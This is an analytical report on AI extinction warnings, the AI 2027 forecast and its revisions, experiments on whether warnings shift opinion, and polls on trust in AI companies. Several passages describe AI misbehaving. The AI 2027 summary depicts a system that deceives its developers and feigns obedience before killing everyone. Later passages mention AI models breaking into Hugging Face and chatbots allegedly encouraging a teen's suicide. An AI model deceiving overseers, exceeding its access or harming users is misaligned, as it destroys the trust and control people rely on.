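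Leopold Aschenbrenner discussed his *Situational Awareness* essays for more than four hours on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, and in September 2024 Ivanka Trump recommended them on X. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder replied in a video that he had underestimated how hard it would be to find enough energy and data. The trends he cited were well documented, but his inference that more computing power would lead to an AI that could replace researchers was weaker, because it relied on comparing AI models with schoolchildren rather than measuring their abilities.

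### *AI 2027*, a story with dates

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, over the next few years. OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research, and a Chinese rival steals one of its models. During 2027 OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that their newest system is deceiving them, and a committee has to decide whether to slow down.

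The story has two endings. In one, the committee keeps racing, and the AI pretends to obey until 2030, when it is able to kill everyone and does. In the other, the company returns to an older, safer design and solves the problem in time, though a small group of officials and executives ends up with enormous power. The authors wrote the disastrous ending first, then added the hopeful one from roughly the same starting point. They said they were trying to predict accurately, not to recommend either course.

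The book by Yudkowsky and Soares is mostly an argument, so a reader who rejects one premise has a reason to reject the conclusion. *AI 2027* instead describes an imagined sequence of events with dates, so anyone can later check how much of it happened. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains how he and his co-authors chose those events. They wrote what they considered most likely for the important points, such as when AI would automate research and whether it would be misaligned, then filled in many details that they knew were individually unlikely.

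Detail could make *AI 2027* more convincing to readers than it was to its authors, even though every added detail makes the whole story less probable. YouGov saw this conjunction fallacy in its extinction polls. Alexander thought *AI 2027* still had an advantage over the story of Sable, because in *AI 2027* people hand over power to the AI gradually and for ordinary commercial reasons. The story of Sable needs one dramatic escape after another, and readers may stop believing at any of them.

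Kokotajlo's forecasting record gave *AI 2027* some authority. In 2021 he had written a blog post predicting events up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said that a reader who missed the post's date could mistake it for a slightly garbled history of those years.

The mathematics behind the dates drew detailed criticism. One version of the model assumed that the length of the tasks AI could complete would keep doubling, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. All the doublings together would then take ten times as long as the first (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10). If the first took five months, AI could do tasks of any length within 50 months, however short the tasks it could do at the start. A critic pointed out that the dates depended mostly on the assumed shape of the curve. Lifland paid the critic $500 for finding errors, but he and Kokotajlo still thought that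 AI could plausibly surpass the best human programmers by 2027.

Narayanan and Kapoor offered an alternative the same month in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expected AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity had, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools. Todd's comparison confirms faster progress in the laboratory, but that doesn't refute their prediction about the wider economy.

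### How the dates moved

The title of AI 2027 led many readers to think that the authors expected superintelligence in 2027. That was only the year they considered most likely (the mode). Their medians, the dates by which they gave superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving, were somewhat later. The two can differ because AI could arrive much later than expected but not much earlier. Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 before publication, but the authors decided that rewriting the story would take too long. They added a note about this to the website in November 2025.

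The authors have since changed their estimates several times:

| Date of estimate | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superintelligence | 2027 the likeliest year, medians somewhat later |
| December 2025 | AI that can automate coding | Kokotajlo's median: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | AI that can automate coding | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | AI that can automate coding | Slightly earlier than in April |
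| November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely during 2027, according to all the authors |

Newspapers reported the December estimates as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said that the authors now expected AI to code by itself in the early 2030s instead of 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected that such reports exaggerated the delay by comparing the old mode, or most likely year, with the new medians, and that some attributed Lifland's estimates to Kokotajlo. The authors had moved their dates back, but by less than the headlines implied, and they admitted that they had not made the old medians or the new mode very prominent.

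The forecast's first test gave a mixed result. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), published in February 2026, found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the story, while most of the other predictions were on schedule. By July, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the pace at about 75%. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead had already moved their forecast dates earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) because AI was improving at programming faster than they had expected.

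A much larger change came in November. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's contribution alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the story on that measure. Less than three months earlier, the probability of this had been below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

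The return to 2027 makes the original forecast look better than it did in January. It supports the authors' methods less strongly, because their newer model had been badly wrong in the other direction. None of the revisions tests the claim that matters most to frightened readers, that AI able to do its own research would turn against people.

### How many people did they reach, and did opinion change?

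*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached seventh place on the *New York Times* list for print and e-book nonfiction and eighth for hardcovers, according to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. These ranks reflect sales relative to other books that week, not the number of copies sold. MIRI had campaigned for preorders, offering online events with Yudkowsky and Soares, the book's authors, to people who preordered. MIRI (2025) said that the pair's interviews and appearances had drawn millions of viewers, and that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it earned.

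The book also reached readers with no special interest in technology. Huntington (2026) reviewed it for an American journal of family medicine in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and a BJGP Life article of the same title recommended it to British family doctors. A year after publication, the news site Zeteo commissioned Soares (2026) to argue the case against a sceptic in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*.

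*AI 2027* spread mainly online. Its authors counted almost a million visitors to the website in the first few weeks. Kokotajlo and Alexander discussed it on Patel's podcast, and a video version by the career advice group 80,000 Hours drew millions of views. In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the United States might need to pause AI development, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well.

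Polls show no clear effect from the book. Concern about extinction and the share of Americans who expected AI to harm society each changed by two points or less between June 2025, three months before publication, and the following spring.

The timing fits *AI 2027* better, since it came out between the March and June polls of 2025, when the share expecting harm to society rose by seven points. But if a million of the roughly 265 million adults in the United States visited the website and all changed their minds, the national figure would move by less than half a point, and ten million would move it by less than four. Readers alone can't account for the rise, although journalists and politicians may have passed the ideas on to people who never saw the original.

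The book's influence on a few powerful people is more plausible than a direct effect on the public, but there is little evidence for it. MIRI reported, while appealing for donations, that several members of Congress had said the book had a valuable effect on their thinking, but it did not name them. The Sanders and Casar bill resembles the book's main demand, but so does the Future of Life Institute's statement of autumn 2025, and the break-ins of summer 2026 gave lawmakers a separate reason to act.

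Yudkowsky's earlier writing probably changed what some influential people believed, but some of those he had hoped to frighten set out to build superintelligence. Piper wrote that the leaders of AI companies had taken ideas about superintelligence from Yudkowsky and others in the early 2000s, and Transformer described his warnings about its power as "intoxicating" as well as alarming.

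## Do warnings about AI change people's minds?

The dates of polls can't show whether a book or a warning changed anyone's mind, but experiments can do better because researchers decide what people read or watch and ask for their views straight afterwards. Researchers have tested headlines, magazine articles, television clips, a public lecture and *Situational Awareness* on about 12,000 people in all. Most groups became more worried after a warning, but the change was measured within a single session, so nobody knows how many people were still more worried a week later.

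### Does fear of extinction crowd out other worries?

Some critics think extinction warnings work too well, because they draw attention away from AI's immediate risks. This view is called the distraction hypothesis. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers argued in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that focusing on extinction in the distant future may keep people from dealing with the dangers AI poses today. Lennard made the same argument in September 2026 in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, and named data centres and military AI as overlooked subjects.

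One worry about AI doesn't necessarily displace another, even though people have limited attention. A frightening story about superintelligence could just as easily make readers more suspicious of the software that screens their job applications.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the hypothesis in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses in advance. The first took place in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. All participants came from Prolific, and nobody could take part twice.

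Three groups of participants each saw five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about existential risk, another about immediate risks and the third about the benefits of AI. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ between groups in topic but not in how sensational they were.

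Participants then rated various effects of AI on three measures: *capability* (how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it), *likelihood* (how likely the problem was within the next ten years) and *impact* (how significant it would be if it happened). Hoes and Gilardi added the last two measures after the first experiment, when they realised that people might consider both likelihood and impact when answering the capability question.

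The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average answer, compared with seeing no headlines. The P value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its P value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so three or four could have passed that test by luck. They also adjusted the P values for the number of tests to account for this.

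| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Change | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks, capability | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | below 0.01 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks, capability | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
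| Immediate risks, likelihood | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Immediate risks, impact | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.01 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The existential headlines made people more likely to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. A change of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 readers moving up one step on the five-point scale. The effect on this belief remained significant after the adjustment in both experiments that used the five-point scale, but not on the ten-point scale.

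Six of the seven changes for immediate risks are also increases, the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis predicts, though only one of the six is significant after the adjustment. The one decrease was in the second experiment, where readers of existential headlines expected immediate harms to matter less if they happened. That result narrowly missed significance and is the best evidence for the hypothesis in these data. Perhaps a biased hiring program seems less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. But the same readers thought immediate harms were, if anything, more likely.

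The third experiment showed no such fall in the perceived impact of immediate harms. It had more participants but wasn't an exact repeat, because it included no Britons and participants rated every statement instead of one picked at random. Hoes and Gilardi concluded that they had no consistent evidence of distraction, a fair reading of mixed results. They also found that people in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely.

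These results don't rule out every version of the hypothesis. Participants rated each danger separately, so they could give them all high scores, but attention is limited. Someone might rate job losses as highly as before but think about them less often, and these ratings wouldn't show that change in salience. The experiments also didn't test editors or legislators. A parliamentary committee with one afternoon for AI could spend all of it on extinction, even if voters still cared about deepfakes.

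Some people do weigh dangers against each other. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 26% of respondents disagreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their most common reason, mentioned by 36% of them, was that other problems mattered more, particularly climate change. For these people, concern about other problems seems to have crowded out concern about extinction by AI, which is not the effect that critics fear.

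### One article or one video

The Existential Risk Observatory tested seven real news items, whereas Hoes and Gilardi wrote their own. In April 2023, while the pause letter was still in the news, the Observatory recruited 350 American adults through Prolific and showed each item to 50 of them.

Before and after the item, participants listed three events that could cause human extinction, estimated the chance that AI would cause it within the next century, and rated their concern from 0 to 10. The first results column below shows the share of participants who added AI to their list or moved it up.

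| Item | Ranked AI higher afterwards | Rise in mean estimate of extinction | Rise in mean concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME, article by Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| CNN, interview with Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC, interview with Gary Marcus | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
| *The Economist*, on how to stop AI "going rogue" | 52% | about 8 points | 1.5 |
| Fox News, video on the White House's response | about 30% | about 8 points | 0.7 |
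| TIME, article by Barten and Yampolskiy | between 30% and 48% | about 4 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News, article quoting Geoffrey Hinton | about 30% | about 4 points | 0.9 |

All seven items raised the average estimate and average concern. Yudkowsky's article, the most extreme of them, had the largest effect on the estimate but not the largest effect on concern.

The differences between items are much less reliable than the overall rise. With 50 people per item, the difference between 48% and 52% is two people. A few people can also change the mean a lot. The CNN interview raised the mean estimate by nine points but was among the items that changed the median least, which suggests that a small number of viewers gave much higher estimates while most hardly changed theirs.

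The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets persuade people more. More than 80% of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNN, CNBC and TIME, compared with about 58% for Fox News. But the items also differed in length, argument and speaker, and longer articles tended to have larger effects. To test trust by itself, a researcher would have to show the same text under different outlets' names.

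The most serious weakness is the lack of a control group. If 50 other people had read an unrelated article between the two sets of questions, some would probably have changed their answers too. People give slightly different numbers when they answer twice, and the first set of questions may make them think harder about extinction. The ranking measure is especially vulnerable because it counted everyone who moved AI up without subtracting anyone who moved it down, so random changes alone would have produced some apparent persuasion.

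The immediate retest is another problem, because someone who has just watched an interview about dangerous AI will easily remember AI when asked to list causes of extinction. Participants could also guess what the researchers hoped to find and answer accordingly. Answers shaped by either effect would be weak evidence of what participants believed the next day.

*Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes the Observatory's earlier and larger round, which had the same weaknesses. It tested ten articles and videos on 500 American and Dutch participants, whose average estimate of the chance of extinction by AI rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Otto acknowledged that the study did not measure how long the effect lasted, but pointed to earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. In a comment on the post, Peter Wildeford warned against drawing conclusions from Prolific samples without reweighting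 them, because the site's users are unusually liberal and educated.

A more recent test used harsher material and got more mixed results. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of extracts from three published articles about catastrophic risks from AI. One extract suggested that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, readers took a worse view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The results were inconclusive on the most relevant question, whether people might lose control of AI, and readers' expectations about AI replacing human workers hardly changed.

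The result for society was very strong, and it came from a question that was worded the same way both times. The result for safety testing is less reliable. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the packet, and that change alone may have made the answers gloomier. They could have checked this against the other 718 participants, who answered the same two sets of questions but read neutral articles in between, but they analysed the Doomsday group by itself.

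The study mainly tested whether describing AI as though it were a person affects readers' views. Half of the 718 participants read articles saying that AI systems "think" and "make decisions", while the other half read the same articles without such language. The wording made little or no difference to their views, and what the articles reported seems to have mattered more. Journalists' use of such language may therefore frighten readers less than critics of the press suppose, at least after a single reading.

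### An hour with Nate Soares

Reading five headlines changes few people's minds about a large subject. A public lecture allows a longer argument and objections. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then talked for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a physics teacher at the university, who raised counterarguments. Soares then took audience questions.

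*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports two surveys that Kestin and Soares gave the audience, one before the event and one after. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed both surveys. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, if companies could keep developing it largely unimpeded. The average, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

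Kestin and Soares give more prominence to the median, which rose from 50% to 70%, but this makes the event sound more persuasive than it was. The median can only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next, and 61% of the audience gave the same answer both times. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

The people who knew least about the subject moved most:

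| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

We would expect this pattern if people were responding to the argument, since those who had heard it before had less to learn. The four groups had also started with similar estimates, so the newcomers were not just catching up with the others. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts could better follow the objections, such as the idea that a chatbot may understand human goals better because it has learned from human writing.

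The groups are tiny, however. The whole change among those with little familiarity came from nine people, whose answers shifted by about 20 points on average, or one answer option in the middle of the scale. Only two experts changed their answers. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event, when people who had just found the argument new and striking might have been more inclined to say they had known little about it.

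The audience was very different from the general public. Its members had chosen to attend an evening lecture about human extinction, and 93% already agreed before Soares spoke that the risk should be a global priority. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 put the risk at 16.2% on average, about a third of the audience's estimate before the talk. Many sceptics presumably didn't attend, so the event can't show how they would have reacted.

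People who have just heard a speaker warn of extinction may also feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. The speaker, Soares, co-wrote the study and runs an institute that campaigns on the subject. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection and the social pressure, and they published figures for the experts that did not help Soares's case. Still, a study run by an outside researcher, with a control group, would have been more convincing.

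### Can a reading move an AI expert?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training, professional experience or published papers in AI, though at Harvard anyone could claim to be an expert. Two-thirds were academics. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", then read a short passage and rated the statements again.

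Each expert received one of four texts at random. Three were warnings: an essay by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which is mainly about technologies other than AI, and an extract from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The fourth, used as a comparison, was a WIRED article about preventing the misuse of AI that did not mention existential risk. With this comparison, Field could check whether a warning had more effect than other reading about AI, which the Observatory could not do.

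This study found no significant change in opinion from any of the texts, although opinion drifted slightly towards concern. The experts rated Russell's essay as the most convincing. Several objected to claims based on extending a trend, which is how Aschenbrenner reached most of his dates. One complained that the writer had extrapolated "naively from a graph", and said that the same reasoning about computer chips would eventually predict impossibly small transistors.

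Field thinks the experts resisted because they had already settled on one of two views of AI. Some regarded it as a tool that people can switch off, while others expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, including self-preservation. A five-minute extract is unlikely to move someone from one view to the other.

This is plausible, and it fits what happened at Harvard, but the study was too small to establish it. Only 87 experts reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each text if they were evenly split. With groups that small, the study would detect a very large change in opinion but could easily miss one as large as Hoes and Gilardi found among ordinary readers. Some answers also had little room to rise, since 77% already agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

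Not all of these experts were familiar with the arguments for existential risk, either. About 63% had at most heard the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek things such as their own survival. Those who knew such terms tended to be more worried. Reading about the arguments may have made them more worried, but people who are already worried are also the most likely to read about them.

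### Belief and action

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that after the warnings of 2023, people accepted that AI might end humanity but did nothing about it. It calls for the public to press for AI regulation, including rules against catastrophic risks, but argues that campaigners should stop leading with extinction.

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why warnings about AI may fail to persuade people. People avoid reminders of their own death, and may cling harder to their existing beliefs when they get one. They also underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast like *AI 2027* feels unrealistic to them. And they respond best to dangers they can connect with their own lives, but nobody has experienced losing control to a superintelligence. The researchers acknowledge that they borrowed these ideas from research on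 other subjects and had no direct evidence that the ideas apply to AI.

The experiments already described are some evidence against the first reason. If mentions of death made people reject the message, Yudkowsky's article should have done badly in the Observatory's test, and existential headlines should not have raised belief in catastrophe. But people may accept a message while a researcher has their attention and avoid the subject afterwards.

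Trippenbach and colleagues also tested messages directly. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four short messages, drawn at random from a pool of 18 (three on each of six themes). Respondents chose which message in each set would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition, and which would make them least likely. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

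This method is good at ranking messages, because people can't call all of them persuasive, but it doesn't measure how well any of them works. A message that always lost to one about children might still move some people to act. Participants also only predicted what they would do, and such predictions are often wrong. In the team's focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw political action as the answer, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The theme that won the test may therefore be a poor way to start a movement.

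The team's other evidence comes from Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, but stayed very low overall, and the Bletchley Park summit made little difference. Searches for "AI suicide" rose far higher in August 2025, after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. Searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero, rose at the same time. But searches are a rough guide to political demand, since most Americans were already telling pollsters they wanted AI regulated.

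Congress's quick response to Jacob Coxon's September 2026 warning of extinction is harder to reconcile with Trippenbach and colleagues' argument. They had said that people lacked a concrete example, and they could reply that break-ins by AI models that summer had provided one. Their argument was also about a lasting public movement, not a burst of attention in Congress.

Campaigners may not have to choose between near and distant dangers. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August 2026, just before Coxon resigned. The firm found one sequence that worked with both conservative and liberal men and women, starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then moving to the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face, and then to future catastrophe. Engagious is a consultancy that tests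 messages, and focus groups are small, so the result gives campaigners something to try but is weak evidence about the public. It agrees with Hoes and Gilardi's result that worries about near and distant harms can rise together.

### From one sitting to national opinion

The effects in these experiments are large enough, in principle, to account for much of the rise in concern in 2023. If every American had read Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about existential risk and the effect had lasted, roughly one in four would have moved up one step in their belief that AI could cause a catastrophe. Pew asked a different question, about daily life, but a shift of that size could plausibly raise the concerned share by about the 14 points seen between 2022 and 2023.

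Both assumptions are generous. Participants in an experiment read the warning because the researcher pays them to, but at home many people skip it, and others read it next to an article that calls it nonsense.

The Observatory's own figures suggest that much of the immediate effect fades or never reaches most people. In its tests, between about 30% and 52% of participants ranked AI higher as a cause of extinction after one article or video. Yet the share who named AI before seeing anything rose by only about five points between December 2022 and April 2023, despite the release of GPT-4, the pause letter and heavy news coverage. The two figures measure slightly different things, but views seem to have changed far more during a half-hour study than they did outside it over those four months.

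The experiments may also understate the effect of warnings in 2023. The Harvard results suggest that people respond most to an argument when it is new to them, and in early 2023 the argument that AI is dangerous was new to nearly everyone. Hoes and Gilardi's participants had already lived through a year of news about AI before they saw the experiment's headlines.

YouGov's extinction series fell by late 2024 and then recovered, which is consistent with warnings having an effect that wears off. A poll taken just after a warning could therefore catch a temporary peak. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported in mid-September that about two-thirds of Americans saw a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, "in the wake of warnings from industry figures". Without results for the same question from a month earlier and a month later, nobody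 can tell how much of that figure came from the warnings or whether it lasted.

To settle the question, researchers would need to recruit a random sample of the population, rather than volunteers from a website, and assign them to see warnings or unrelated articles over several weeks in the places where they normally get their news. They would ask Pew's and YouGov's questions word for word, to compare any effect with the national figures, and ask them again after one month and after six. They would also need an unprompted question to measure salience and a measure of behavior, such as the petition in Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment.

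Such a study would be expensive. It would need about 4,400 people in each group at the final interview to have a good chance of detecting a three-percentage-point difference in the share who are concerned. A third group could spend the same weeks using a new AI system, which would help separate the effect of warnings from the effect of the technology. The study could no longer reproduce the conditions of early 2023, though, because almost everyone has now heard that AI might be dangerous.

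A cheaper option would be to use a large daily survey that happened to be under way when someone next resigned as Coxon did. Researchers could compare people who answered just before the news with those who answered just after it, then interview both groups again later.

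## Does the public trust AI companies, and does it want them slowed?

A warning can persuade people that AI is dangerous without changing what they think of the companies that build it. People who distrust the companies may still not want the government to slow or stop them, because they may trust the government even less. A good poll therefore has separate questions about whether AI is dangerous, whether people trust the companies, and whether the government should restrain them. Readers also need to know who paid for the poll, since several sponsors campaign for restraint.

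### Trust in the companies

In a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters, 82% agreed that technology executives could not be trusted "to self-regulate the AI industry". The AI Policy Institute, which sponsored the poll, said in its founding announcement that the field needed an organisation to "gauge and shape public opinion". Agree-or-disagree wording tends to increase agreement, so it probably raised the figure. Self-regulation is also a narrow test of trust, since someone can admire Google's products and still not want Google to write its own rules.

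Pew asked a more neutral question and found less distrust. According to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*, 59% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop AI responsibly, and 67% had little or no confidence that the government could regulate it effectively. Pew had also published the 59% figure in April 2025, and some of the attitudes in its 2026 report came from earlier surveys, so this may be one result reported twice.

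Gallup and Bentley University have asked since 2023 whether Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly. The share with a lot or some trust rose from 21% that year to 31% in May 2025, when Gallup surveyed 3,007 adults for *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly* (2025). Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reported that it had since fallen to 27%. Trust rose between 2023 and 2025, when former OpenAI employees made their best-known accusations. But the question covers all businesses that use AI, including banks and shops, so many respondents may not have been thinking of OpenAI.

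Opinion of the developers themselves declined more clearly. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked whether the people and organisations leading AI development represented respondents' interests. In both April 2025 and March 2026, only 5% said yes, while the share who said no rose from 37% to 47%. Most of that increase was matched by a fall in the share who said they didn't know enough to judge.

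None of these polls measured whether respondents thought the companies were reckless. A company can fail to represent people's interests, or use their data in ways they dislike, without being careless about safety.

In Britain, only 18% of adults were confident in May 2023 that technology companies would develop AI responsibly, and 68% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate it (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*). In a 2025 Gallup survey, 72% of Americans wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety, 48% wanted the government to do it, and 37% wanted each company to do it (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*).

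### The deaths of two teenagers

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play invented characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after months of conversations with one of them. Garcia alleged that the company had designed its product to keep children hooked, that the chatbot had sent her son sexual messages and posed as a therapist, and that the product had not got him help when he mentioned suicide. She also sued Google, which had hired the company's founders and licensed its technology.

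Character.AI said it was heartbroken. It announced stricter limits for minors and a message directing users who mention self-harm to a crisis line. In court, it argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's output, but in May 2025 the judge declined to accept this at that stage and let most of the case proceed. Google said it had no part in designing or running the app. Late in 2025, Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether her allegations were true.

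Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it, and that it encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him harmful information and discouraged him from telling his family. They also alleged that OpenAI had compressed months of planned safety testing of its GPT-4o model into a week to launch ahead of Google.

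OpenAI said it was deeply saddened. It acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges, and it introduced parental controls the next month. In a court filing that November, the company denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been suicidal before he used it, and that he had broken the terms of use by getting around its safeguards.

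In complaints and defence filings, each side picks the messages that help its case. The number of deaths is also poor evidence by itself. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be over a million people. Among so many people, some would have died whatever the chatbot wrote. Full transcripts and the company's testing records are much better evidence of whether the chatbot made things worse and whether the company's managers should have known.

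These lawsuits gave people a reason unrelated to extinction to call the companies reckless. Jan Leike had complained in 2024 that safety at OpenAI had come second to products, but he was mainly worried about systems that did not exist yet. The Raines accused the company of the same haste and said it had already led to their son's death. People who consider superintelligence a fantasy can still fully accept that accusation. Garcia and Matthew Raine testified in September 2025 before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, who a year later heard Daniel Kokotajlo's warnings about loss of control.

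It is hard to tell how much the lawsuits changed public opinion. Gallup found that among adults under 30, trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 30% to 20% between 2025 and 2026, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. The Raines filed their lawsuit between the two surveys, and stories about chatbots and teenagers may matter most to young adults. But over the same year, the share of this group who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75%, which could also have lowered their trust.

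### How many people want AI slowed?

Between a third and nearly three-quarters of Americans said in 2023 polls that they wanted AI slowed, depending on the answers pollsters offered. The table draws on AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) and *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, which describes a survey by the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies the moral status of AI.

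| Sponsor | Question or choice | For restraint | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | "Slow down" AI or develop it "more quickly" | 72% | 12% more quickly |
| AI Policy Institute | Whether it would be good if progress "was stopped or significantly slowed" | 62% | 26% disagreed |
| AI Policy Institute | A "legally enforced pause" on advanced AI research | 49% | 25% opposed |
| Sentience Institute | Whether the pace is too fast, fine or too slow | 49% | 30% fine, 2.5% too slow |
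| Public First | Slow down, speed up or continue at about the same pace | 33% | 39% same pace, 11% speed up |

The 72% figure became the best known. The AI Policy Institute compared it with 8% who wanted AI to go faster, but AI Impacts lists that 8% as the answer to a different question. More importantly, respondents could not choose to keep the current pace. When Public First offered that option, it was the most popular answer.

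A later survey of 1,053 people, the AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Survey*, found the same effect within a single sample. 50% agreed that it would be good if progress stopped or slowed significantly, but when the same people had to choose between progress "going faster" and "going slower", 83% chose slower. So about a third leaned towards caution without wanting a large slowdown.

In that survey, taken while Joe Biden was president, 76% of Republicans agreed that a halt or a large slowdown would be good, compared with 43% of Democrats. By September 2026, under President Trump, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. The questions differ, but this is further evidence that people want AI restrained more when the other party is in power.

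The 2026 figures come from the AP-NORC Center, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, neither of which campaigns on AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 adults held that view, while about a quarter considered the pace about right and 8% too slow. In 2023, the Sentience Institute found that 49% thought AI was developing too fast, but 19% were unsure. Among those who gave an opinion, the figure was 60%, so most of the apparent rise may come from how the two surveys handled uncertainty.

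AP-NORC polled people about two weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation, when the news was full of warnings about AI. But Pew's report from earlier in the year had also found that roughly two-thirds of respondents thought AI was advancing too quickly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same month as the AP-NORC poll, found that Americans wanted development slowed but not stopped.

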